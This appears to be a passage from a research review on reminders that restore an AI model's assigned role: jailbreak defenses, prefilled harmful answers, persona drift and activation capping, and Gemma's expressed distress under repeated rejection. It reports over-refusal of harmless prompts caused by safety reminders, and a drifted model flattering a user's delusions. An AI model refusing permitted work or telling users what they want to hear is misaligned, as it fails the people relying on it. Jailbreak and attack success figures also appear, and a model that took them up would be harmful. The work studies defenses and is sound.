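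The advantage disappeared when the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combined following the prompt, fluency and answering the question, the same model scored 0.43 with the prompt first and 0.17 with it last. The 27-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Perhaps the models treated a prompt after the user's message as part of that message, and so as something the user could overrule. A school might therefore need to place the prompt differently for a student who argues with Inès's rules than for one whose conversation has filled up with English.

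Tests of safety reminders also favour a late position, though they don't compare positions directly. In *PANDAS* (2025), a reminder in the system prompt helped against a few harmful examples, helped less as their number grew, and made matters worse at 128. If the reminder lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by a constant amount, its effect could seem to fade once nearly every answer was harmful, but it couldn't reverse. Examples of refusals placed before the user's prompt had limited effect in the same study. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large reduction in harmful answers from one refusal placed after everything else. The studies differed in other ways, so position may not explain all of the difference in results.

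If all examples counted equally, one refusal would cancel only about one harmful answer. Chen and colleagues attribute the refusal's strength to safety training, which has already taught the model to refuse many kinds of harmful request. The model has had no comparable training to give French answers as Inès, so a single one may not outweigh twenty in English. Chen and colleagues also say the refusal pulls the model's representation of the harmful request back to where it was. But text placed after the request can't change how the model has already represented it, which is also true of the corrections that Ding studied.

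Anthropic says that modifying the prompt cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 61% to 2% in one case, which is the largest reported effect of a warning. The security company Barracuda, in *New AI hacking technique* (2024), describes the modification as a warning on both sides of the prompt. Either copy could have caused most of the drop, so the result doesn't show which position works better.

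Each added example also moves a reminder at the start further from the question, so it is hard to tell whether distance or contrary evidence weakens the reminder. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) separates the two by inserting varying amounts of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, between a protective system prompt and a harmful request. When the inserted text was short, the prompt kept up with methods that change the model's activations, but it fell behind when the text was longer, so distance seems to matter even without bad examples. A test for Inès could put the reminder in each of the four positions used in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025), which are the beginning and end of the system prompt and of the user's message. Running each position with twenty English answers, and again with neutral text of the same length, would show how much of the reminder's lost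 influence comes from the English.

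## Safety reminders after a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. It does not change the model's weights, so the model retains its refusal training, which a reminder can draw on.

Most tests of such reminders measure whether they prevent harmful answers. Researchers place the reminder in the context before the attack or alongside it, then count how often the model refuses. Restoring safe behaviour after the model has complied is probably harder, because its harmful answer is already part of the context. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) suggests that a model's earlier unsafe answers may make further compliance more likely.

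### The original self-reminder

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, proposed adding text before and after the user's message. The text before it tells ChatGPT to be responsible, avoid harmful or misleading content and answer the query responsibly. The text after it repeats the first two instructions. The researchers took the name "self-reminder" from a psychological technique in which people leave themselves cues, though here the operator writes the reminder.

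The researchers took 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website, keeping only those that worked on the undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. They combined each prompt with 10 harmful requests, giving 580 test samples, and ran each sample five times. All but one of the prompts involved a different persona for the model, so reminding it that it is "a responsible ChatGPT" is close to reminding it of its default role as an assistant.

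| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.7% | 69.6% |

Vicuna had the smallest proportional improvement, and its developers had not emphasised training it to refuse. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder helps only if the model already has the values the reminder refers to.

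Reminders both before and after the message worked better than a reminder on only one side. A single reminder worked better before the message than after it, although other experiments favoured reminders placed late in the context. Those experiments filled the context with many bad examples, whereas here the reminder was at most one message away from the answer.

The result closest to recovery comes from a separate test in which the attacker tried to get ChatGPT to reveal email addresses. The reminder cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 62.6% to 21.0%. Another jailbreak included an apparent agreement from the model in the context, and the reminder cut its success rate only from 93.2% to 80.0%. The difference is smaller in log-odds, which the reminder lowered by 1.8 and 1.2 respectively. For another set of addresses, it lowered them by 2.0 and 0.7, so the reminder seems to have been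 weaker once the model appeared to have agreed. However, the two jailbreaks also differed in other ways, and the model had not written the agreement itself.

### Harmless requests that the model refuses

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) adapted the self-reminder to attacks that unfold over several messages, as a baseline for its own defence. A system prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to consider where the whole conversation was heading, and the original reminder surrounded every user message. Across seven kinds of attack, each tried on 120 harmful behaviours, the attacks' average success rate fell from 74.9% to 44.0%. The reduction varied widely, with one attack falling from 45.0% to 11.7% and another only from 90.8% to 71.7%.

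The reminder was present from the first turn, so this also tests prevention, not recovery. The model received the reminder again after any lapse, but an attack counts as a success if the model complies even once, so a model that recovered on the next turn would get the same score as one that kept complying.

The reminder also reduced the share of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects that the model answered in full. Across two sets of these prompts, it fell from 93.0% to 61.1%, even though the system prompt told the model not to refuse just because a topic was sensitive. Xie and colleagues had found little harm to ordinary tasks such as summarising and translating, but even a cautious model would rarely refuse those tasks. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that a model given a self-reminder refused 0.13% of ordinary requests, but 83.6% of the harmless requests in a test designed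 to provoke false refusals.

A reminder could reduce harmful answers by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it refuse more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests it refuses. z converts a proportion into units of a standard normal distribution. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

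They tried eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. In every model, prompts that put refusal first gave a lower c than prompts that put direct answers first, with averages of 0.30 and 0.55. Differences in d′ were smaller, and their direction varied between models. Clearer instructions made the models refuse more but did not reliably improve d′. The evidence is weaker for the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which received only about 30 requests each.

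The same formulas give a rough idea of what happened in Miah and colleagues' test. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, and so does every harmless prompt without a full answer, the reminder moved c from about 1.1 to 0.1 and d′ from 0.8 to 0.4. By this estimate, the model refused far more often and was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The fall in d′ may be an artifact, because attackers had several attempts and a partial answer is not a refusal. But a better reminder need not make a model refuse so many harmless prompts. When Miah and colleagues trained a model to reason about the user's intent, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time and the model still answered 93.3% of the harmless prompts.

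Inserting a reminder only when it seems necessary can reduce false refusals. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* uses a classifier on the model's internal activity to select a safety reminder, an encouragement to be helpful, both or neither. Compared with a safety reminder on every request, this raised attack success from 30.5% to 35.2% but cut false refusals from 85.2% to 55.7%.

Other methods act after the model has started to respond, which brings them closer to recovery. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) checks a vision-language model's state at regular intervals during its answer, and adds a learned prompt if a detector classifies that state as harmful. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) inserts a natural-language reminder into a model's reasoning. This followed the observation that safe responses often contained passages in which the model questioned the request, while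 unsafe ones almost never did.

### Opening the assistant's turn again

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) remind the model by inserting the tokens that open an assistant turn, with no written instruction. These tokens normally appear only at the start of a chat model's answer.

At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer. It adds the role marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. The model is now at the start of a new message, with the harmful text in its context. If it begins to refuse, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. If it doesn't, the software discards the copy and the original answer continues.

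To test this at different depths, Zhang and colleagues took long harmful answers from a GPT model that they had fine-tuned to misbehave, and used the first part of each as a prefill for the model under test. After a 100-token prefill, Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than a quarter of the requests on one test set. At greater depths, up to 2,500 tokens, its refusal rate fell towards a range of 0 to 15% across four test sets. With the role marker, it refused at least 90% of requests at every depth. Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers insert the marker directly, so they added a second assistant message containing only the word "assistant". That message adds a new marker, but the word itself may have contributed to the refusals.

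The table compares the marker with other methods on Gemma 2 9B. It gives the model's refusal rates after 500 tokens of harmful text, as a range over the four test sets, and its false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

| Method | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training to refuse partway through an answer | 47.0 to 61.3% | 12.8% |
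| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0 to 98.7%, and 99.2% on one set | 20.6% |
| Role marker | 79.2 to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Reading the internal state at the marker | 99.7 to 100% | 0.4% |

The marker's false alarm rate was at most 0.6% on each of seven ordinary benchmarks. The XSTest figures are harder to compare because the unaided model refused 14.0% of those prompts. The 6.2% and 0.4% therefore probably count only alarms raised by the checks, not refusals the model would have given anyway.

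The variant in the last row of the table writes no extra text. The software inserts the marker, reads the model's activations there and passes them to a simple classifier, which decides whether to stop. In the open models, this kept refusals close to 100% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. Each check adds about 25 milliseconds, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use this method. Further training can also weaken it. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, one jailbreak succeeded against Gemma 2 9B half the time, up from 2%.

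### A bare marker against a worded question

A prefill only imitates compliance, because the model does not write the harmful text. Zhang and colleagues also ran jailbreaks in which the model wrote its own answer, with a check every 25 tokens. The table shows the average success rate of four attacks on 50 harmful requests.

| Model | No defence | Worded question | Role marker | Internal state at the marker |
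|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 31.5% | 5.0% |

The worded question beat the marker on four of the five models, so leaving out the words has no general advantage. According to Zhang and colleagues, such questions fail mainly on reasoning models, which have to write at length before they judge well. With the marker, a model has to write only the first few words of a message. But the marker also did worse on the DeepSeek reasoning model that the researchers tested, which they attribute to that model's weaker safety training.

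Zhang and colleagues suggest that a marker without any content works because of how developers train refusals. The model learns to refuse at the start of its turn, directly after the marker, and to continue smoothly once an answer is under way. A second marker puts it back at the point where it has learned to decide whether to refuse.

Their measurements of the model's activations fit this account. At an inserted marker, the activations for harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answer grew longer, and a simple classifier separated them with over 99.5% accuracy. At the last ordinary token of the answer, the two overlapped much more. In one example from Gemma, internal features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text but became active at the marker. The model apparently had the information that its answer was harmful but was not acting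 on it.

It may simply be that any break in the text helps, because the model no longer has to finish a sentence that someone else began. The researchers found a much weaker signal of harm in the activations at a line break than at the marker, but that comparison did not measure refusals. Replacing the marker with a line break or a neutral heading, and giving the model the same 20 tokens to respond, would show how many of the refusals depend on the marker.

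The worded question asks the model to judge a text and doesn't tell it that it is a responsible assistant, so it isn't a role reminder either. These experiments therefore don't show whether an operator should use a bare marker or a sentence that states the model's role.

### Whether stopping an answer restores the role

The clean baseline for a harmful request is to refuse from the beginning. With Any-Depth Alignment, the model gives part of a harmful answer before refusing, and if checks run every 100 tokens, the user may already have read a paragraph of it. This is much better than a complete answer, but whether the model has recovered depends on what it does next.

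Zhang and colleagues did not continue the conversations, so their refusal rates measure how often an answer was successfully interrupted. A test of recovery would leave the stopped answer in the context, turn off the checks and make two more requests, one similarly harmful and one harmless. If the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one normally, it would have returned to the assistant role. If it refused both, it would have become too cautious, and if it complied with the harmful request, it would have relapsed. An operator could also delete the stopped answer before continuing, but any improvement might then come from the deletion.

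The two variants also differ in how much the model does. With the plain marker, the model writes the refusal, which is at least some assistant behaviour. In the other variant, a classifier monitors the model's activations and stops the answer, which can happen without any change in the model's behaviour.

I expect neither would do much for an assigned role. The marker works because training linked it to refusals, but training didn't link it to being a French tutor called Inès. If her system prompt is still in the context, a new marker might give the model another chance to follow the prompt, but all her answers already start with the marker, and twenty of them were still in English.

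### When the commitment returns before the refusal

A model's behaviour can lag behind a change in what the text means. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found this in *Question, Then Affirm*, where they questioned and reaffirmed harmful statements in the input. The experiment is only an analogy for role reminders because it didn't question or reaffirm the model's role, but it is useful because they measured both the explicit commitment and the internal state linked to refusing.

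Qwen3.5-VL-27B received each statement in three forms. The first was a plain assertion. The second turned the statement into a question, which withdraws the speaker's commitment to it. The third followed that question with an affirmation, which restores the commitment. If refusal depended only on the meaning of the whole message, the model should refuse the first and third forms equally often.

| Form of the statement | Refused, out of 108 | Rate |
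|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 32 | 29.6% |
| Question | 9 | 8.3% |
| Question with affirmation | 21 | 19.4% |

The affirmation restored 12 of the 23 lost refusals. In 13 sets, the model refused the assertion but not the question or the affirmed version. Its outputs for the affirmed version preserved and explicitly endorsed the original claim in all 13 sets, while none of its 12 valid outputs for the question did. The affirmation fully restored the commitment there but not the refusal, though the researchers had selected these sets for exactly that mismatch.

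Xu and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separates inputs it refuses from inputs it answers, and measured how far 105 other samples lay along it. Turning the assertion into a question shifted the activations away from refusal in 99 of the samples. On average, the affirmation reversed 63% of this shift.

The remaining difference affected what the model did. In the 13 selected cases, the researchers kept the affirmed text but replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from the plain assertion, and the model then refused in 12. Removing only the part of the difference that matched the shift caused by the question produced 11 refusals. Removing only the rest of the difference produced none, and neither did random changes of the same size. So some of the question's effect remained after the affirmation had reversed the question's meaning.

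The probable reason is that the affirmation can't change what the model had already computed when it read the question. Ding gave the same explanation for why withdrawn statements keep influencing a model.

A fixed correction, averaged from the 13 cases, also restored refusal in 11 of 15 new cases, while random changes restored it in at most 2. The correction also made the model refuse 2 of 26 harmless inputs that it had previously answered. The samples are small and come from one model, which had originally refused fewer than a third of the plain assertions.

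If roles behave in a similar way, a model might say it is a responsible assistant after a reminder but still be more likely to comply with harmful requests than before the jailbreak. Researchers could test this by measuring refusals and the position along the refusal direction in a clean conversation, after a jailbreak, and after a reminder. They could also ask the model to name its role at each stage, to see whether that answer returns to normal before the other two measures do.

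## Drift in conversations about feelings and consciousness

Conversations in which a user confides in a chatbot or asks whether it is conscious can move the model out of its assistant role, even though the user isn't attacking it. Lu and colleagues tracked this movement in the model's activations, much as Xu and colleagues did for refusal, and found that the user's latest message predicted well where the model would be next. Changing the subject might therefore bring a model back to its role without any reminder.

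### Measuring distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each of their 275 characters had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, including how it views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model identified the answers in which the model had fully taken on the character. The researchers averaged the activations over every token of those answers, which gave one long list of numbers, or vector, per character. They did the same for the model's default answers. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

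Assistant Axis = average for default answers − average over the characters

The researchers then projected the activations of any new answer onto this direction. A high value means the model is internally close to its default, and a low value means it is closer to a typical character. Consultants and reviewers are near the assistant end, while ghosts and bards are far from it.

Steering activations along the axis also changes behaviour. Qwen, prompted to act as an economist, normally named the company that developed it when the user asked where it came from. After the researchers steered its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

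### Which messages move a model

The researchers studied drift by having other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. All three models moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They stayed near it in coding conversations and mostly in writing ones, where Gemma drifted somewhat.

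Answers far from the assistant end tended to follow messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what its experience was like, wanted writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful. Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing and how-to questions tended to keep the model near its default.

Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the position of the model's next answer. The messages explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. They should have predicted this movement much better if each emotional message pushed the model a step further away. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

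That conclusion is plausible, but the study did not include the previous position in the prediction, so it doesn't show how much that position matters. The messages came from all four kinds of conversation, and the prediction could have been fairly accurate just from the difference between therapy and coding conversations. A message also reflects the conversation so far, because a user complains that the model is "still hedging" only after it has hedged. A better test would send the same message to a model that had drifted and to one that had not.

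Distance from the assistant end is an imprecise warning sign of harmful behaviour. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a character to play and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The model's position after the first answer correlated only moderately with how often it answered the request harmfully (r = 0.39 to 0.52). When the model played an angel or a demon, it was about equally far from the assistant end, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end.

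### Coming back through a change of subject

If the latest message matters most, a drifted model should return when the user asks for something ordinary. Lu and colleagues describe one conversation where this happened. They told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its position moved far from the assistant end. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, but requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough of these requests, Qwen was in its normal range again. It had complied with every earlier unethical request, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

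Nobody had reminded Qwen that it was an assistant, and the instruction to play the broker was still in its context. But refusing half the time is only a partial recovery, because the three models gave harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions without a jailbreak. Qwen's internal position had therefore recovered more fully than its behaviour, at least in this one conversation.

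If an ordinary request restores the model's usual behaviour because its position depends on the latest message, another question about consciousness could make it drift again just as quickly. The model would behave normally when helping with a spreadsheet but be no steadier on the subject that caused the drift. Researchers could test this by letting a model drift in a philosophical conversation, inserting five practical requests, and then repeating an earlier philosophical question. They would need to compare the answer with those from a clean conversation and from a version with a role reminder in place of the practical requests.

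Bounded tasks may not restore every part of the role either. In *ContextEcho*, coding sessions made several models state personal preferences more readily, but Lu and colleagues' coding conversations stayed near the assistant end of the axis. Stated preferences and position on the axis may therefore reflect different things. A model could have a normal position on the axis and still answer questions about itself differently.

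When a user is distressed, the operator can hardly switch the conversation to an unrelated task, but the model can help with a practical question on the same subject, such as what to say to a friend or how to find a therapist. A bounded task like this might help the user and bring the model closer to its usual role, though the study did not test this.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' own remedy is a form of steering that they call activation capping, although here it sets a minimum. At each token, the software updates the activations h as follows:

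h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3 units of v to bring the position to 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

The researchers had to cap activations at several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They set the minimum, τ, close to the average position of the model's default answers. Capping therefore probably adjusts many ordinary answers that fall a little below that average, although Anthropic describes it as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave the normal range.

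Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not worsen, and some rose slightly. The researchers used these same tests to choose which layers to cap and the minimum value, so results may be somewhat worse on new tests. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded at least 65% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26% or more.

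In one of the longer conversations, a simulated user told Qwen that it was becoming conscious. Qwen hedged at first. The user kept pushing and mentioned that their family was worried about them, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," and later called the user a pioneer. When the researchers replayed the user's messages word for word with capping switched on, Qwen discussed AI consciousness with appropriate caution and encouraged healthier behaviour. In other replays, capped models still offered emotional support but suggested that isolated users also turn to other people.

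The user's messages were the same in both versions, so capping worked even though the pressure continued. But capping was on from the first message, so the replay shows only that it can prevent drift. Testing whether it can also reverse drift would mean switching it on after Qwen had started to encourage the user, with those answers still in the context.

### Capping compared with a reminder

Capping adds no text, so a user can't argue with it and it can't drop out of the context, as Paul's persona did. It also acts on every token, whereas a reminder gets further from the current question as the conversation continues. But like other steering, it requires access to the model's internals, which Inès's school doesn't have, so the school would have to use text instead.

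A reminder can name the role the model should return to, whereas capping only limits how far the model moves from its default. Llama represented a tutor as close to the assistant, so capping might do Inès little harm, but it includes no instruction to speak French. Capping could also make a vampire or a ghost less convincing. It doesn't rule out role-play altogether, since capped Qwen was still willing to play the information broker, while redirecting the user to ethical alternatives.

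When a user asks about consciousness, a reminder that the model is an AI without feelings would supply the answer, as the anchor in *ContextEcho* did for preferences. Capping avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues would prefer a nuanced reply to a flat denial that an AI could have experiences. They objected to drifted Qwen because it flattered the user's beliefs instead of considering the question. A reminder to be honest about uncertainty and not to encourage delusions would address this flattery more directly, but their study did not compare capping with any reminder.

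### When two models talk to each other

When two models talk to each other, there is no user to change the subject, and if one drifts, its reply may make the other drift too. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, conversations between two copies usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic communication. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

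An attractor state is a pattern of behaviour that a conversation tends to settle into wherever it starts. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) looked for such states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. It compared the meaning of the models' messages rather than their activations. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last messages fell within a range of meanings characteristic of that model, even though all debates on a topic opened the same way. These ranges were broad, and the topic still partly determined where a debate ended.

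When they then paired different models, the two ended an average of 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual endpoint and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved to 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano to 0.67. Models also picked up habits from their partners. Those paired with Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, which resembles the self-reflection that moved Lu and colleagues' models away from the assistant end.

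A different partner can keep a model from settling in its usual place, but the model doesn't just move towards the partner's usual place. The models also moved sideways by about 0.8 on the same scale, which is more than any model's average movement towards its partner. Some of this movement may be ordinary variation between runs.

The different partner was there from the first turn, so these debates don't show how a model leaves a state it has already reached. Ko and Geiping did not insert reminders or replace a partner midway. A direct test would be to let two copies settle over ten turns, then replace one or give it a new task.

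### Reminders in consumer chatbots

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". For example, it might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but break its rules many messages later. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the training's influence on its replies must be weakening. OpenAI gave no figures for this decline. ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions, but that reminder is for the user and doesn't restate the model's role.

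Anthropic's long-conversation reminder is addressed to the model but appears at the end of the user's message, so the model has to distinguish it from imitations typed by the user. In its published instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic promises that genuine reminders will never reduce Claude's restrictions, and advises caution about tagged text that encourages Claude to act against its values. Anthropic can therefore use reminders to make a drifting model more careful, but not to relax restrictions on an overly careful one.

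Anthropic has not published a measurement of the reminder's effect. Outsiders would also find it hard to reproduce the app's conditions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, concludes from Claude Fable 5.1's account of its own context that the published prompt leaves out important parts of what the model receives.

UX Magazine quotes a user whose long conversations with Claude all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. This is an anecdote, but it points to a real risk that reminders could contribute to drift. A reminder about the model's behaviour can become a subject of conversation, and Lu and colleagues associate talk about the model's own behaviour with drift.

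OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in a later chat. The notes remind the model of the user's situation, not of its own role. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. In long single conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%. OpenAI had also changed the model's training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the notes.

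Some of the reported progress involves no inserted text. OpenAI estimates that an earlier update reduced answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80% across several mental-health subjects. The Decoder reports that OpenAI rated the updated GPT-5 over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

The most direct published test of recovery also did not use a reminder. Anthropic took real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and had newer models take over partway through without a system prompt. The new model treats the old answers as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.5 still responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1. A better-trained model can therefore often recover with the bad answers still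 in its context. Repeating the test with the long-conversation reminder would show how much the reminder contributes.

The same models did much worse in a similar test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of those conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations in which the earlier answers were bad, so these rates are hard to compare with the first set. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that encouraged the model to push back, which users sometimes found excessive. It had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this probably explains Opus's low score.

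## A model's own distress under repeated rejection

Some models start to sound distressed when a user keeps telling them that their answer to an arithmetic puzzle is wrong. Researchers have tried calming instructions, kinder feedback and rewriting the model's earlier answers, but none of these reliably prevented it. One model stopped sounding distressed once the rejections stopped, even with the whole conversation still in context.

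### Rejecting every answer

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer, usually with a neutral message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." The tasks included number puzzles with no solution, simple questions such as the capital of France, and requests from real chat logs. Each conversation had three to eight turns.

Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative passage in each answer and scored it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (a complete breakdown). Only openly emotional language counted as frustration, so trying many approaches did not. A second judge rescored 260 answers and came within one point of the first on 78% of them.

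Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had by far the strongest reaction. In the eight-turn conversations, its mean score rose from 1.5 on the first answer to 5.5 on the eighth, and by then more than 70% of conversations had reached 5 or higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also scored high but stayed coherent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, apologised for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". The Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo models scored 5 or more in fewer than 1% of cases.

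These scores measure what a model writes, so "distress" and "frustration" here refer only to what it expresses. Soligo and colleagues say their evidence can't show whether the answers reflect internal states, role-play or patterns learned from human writing, so it doesn't settle whether a model feels anything.

The distress also seems to come partly from the training that gives Gemma its default role. Soligo and colleagues had chat models and their pre-trained versions continue the same partial answers. When the opening was neutral, Gemma's chat version introduced strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its pre-trained version. The chat versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. If the trained assistant is prone to distress, reminding Gemma 3 that it is an AI assistant may do little good. None of the experiments on rejection tested such a reminder.

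### Calming text

The closest thing to a role reminder in these tests was reassuring text that Soligo and colleagues wrote to get calm answers from Gemma for training. A passage before the puzzle told the model that it was "naturally calm and centered". After each rejection, the user added encouragement, such as "Stay positive" and a statement that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible would both be wins. In three-turn conversations, mean frustration fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of the answers still scored 5 or more.

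In a separate test, the researchers replaced each rejection with a neutral reply such as "Okay" or "Continue". Gemma's mean score on the impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7, and almost no answers reached 5. The calming text brought the mean most of the way back to this baseline, to 2, but it still failed badly in about one answer in ten. Those failures may matter more than the average for an agent that runs unattended.

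Besides describing a calm character, the text had an added sentence that allowed the model to conclude that a puzzle was impossible. At least one of the puzzles came with a false assurance that someone had verified a solution. The added sentence could explain much of the improvement, since a model that may declare a puzzle impossible no longer has to keep failing at it. Testing the passage and the sentence separately would show how much each contributed.

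The reassurance was there from the first message, so the test measured whether it prevented distress. A reader of the online summary of *Gemma Needs Help* suggested telling a model to take a moment to calm down once it was upset, which would test recovery. Soligo and colleagues came closest to testing this when they cut off very distressed answers 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them and had several models continue. No model consistently recovered. Even a version of Gemma that they had trained to stay calm scored 5 or more in 38% of its continuations. But all of these models were partway through a distressed answer. A new turn might have helped, as it did when Zhang and colleagues inserted a role marker into harmful answers.

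### Twenty rejections

Shah and Africa (2026), in *Gemma Gets Help*, extended the test to 20 turns with the same Gemma model. They used everyday requests and trick questions, such as what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The user rejected correct answers too, so the best response was often to stand by the first answer. Mean frustration rose from about 1 to 8.0 by the last turn on the trick questions, and it reached 7.2 on the everyday requests.

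The system prompt in these conversations offered the model a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. By turn 20, the model had used the command in 49% of the puzzle conversations and 36% of the others. Gautam and colleagues later reported similar rates of 47% and 42% in a more formal version of the test. When the user accepted the answers, the rate was essentially zero, so the offer alone doesn't explain the behaviour. But the offer mentions frustration, which could have encouraged the model to express more of it once the rejections began.

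Late in these conversations, the model often stopped writing in the first person. It called itself "this unit" and treated its deletion as a procedure to carry out for its developers. Shah and Africa see this as a change of persona and not just a stronger emotion. If they are right, the model had departed from its role.

### Why encouragement seemed to backfire

If harsh feedback caused the distress, kinder wording should help. Shah and Africa replaced the neutral rejections with messages like "Great effort! You're getting closer!" while still telling the model it was wrong. In the puzzle conversations, this lowered frustration in the early turns and cut self-deletion to about a quarter. But in the conversations that lasted to turn 20, mean frustration was higher than with neutral rejections. They compare encouragement to a pressure cooker that holds frustration back until it breaks out more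 violently.

A simpler explanation is that encouragement left more of the conversations with high frustration to be counted at turn 20. A conversation ended when the model deleted itself, usually after its frustration had been rising. About half the conversations with neutral feedback ended this way, and they were probably among those with the most frustration, whereas only about 12% did with encouragement.

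An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that in each condition, 50 of 100 conversations would have a frustration score of 9 at turn 20 and the other 50 a score of 7. If 49 of the high-scoring conversations end early under neutral feedback, the remaining conversations average 7.0. If only 12 end early under encouragement, the average is 7.9, even though encouragement hasn't raised the score of any conversation. Running the same test without the deletion command would show whether the reversal is real.

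Insults did not increase frustration more than neutral rejections did. When insulted, the model tended to blame the user instead of itself, and its frustration scores levelled off earlier and lower. Being told the answer is wrong therefore seems to matter more than how politely the user says so.

### Rewriting the model's past answers

Shah and Africa also tested whether the model was copying its own earlier distress. They took conversations that had reached a frustration score of 6 by turn 5 or turn 10 and rewrote all the model's earlier answers in a calm, neutral tone, keeping their factual content. The user then resumed rejecting every answer, and the score returned to 5 or more within five to seven turns.

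In another version, they rewrote the answers as positive self-talk, changing a remark about finding the puzzle challenging, for example, into one about a great opportunity to think. Frustration returned in much the same way. Sometimes the model also asked why the user kept saying it was wrong if it had been calm all along, and then suddenly became distressed.

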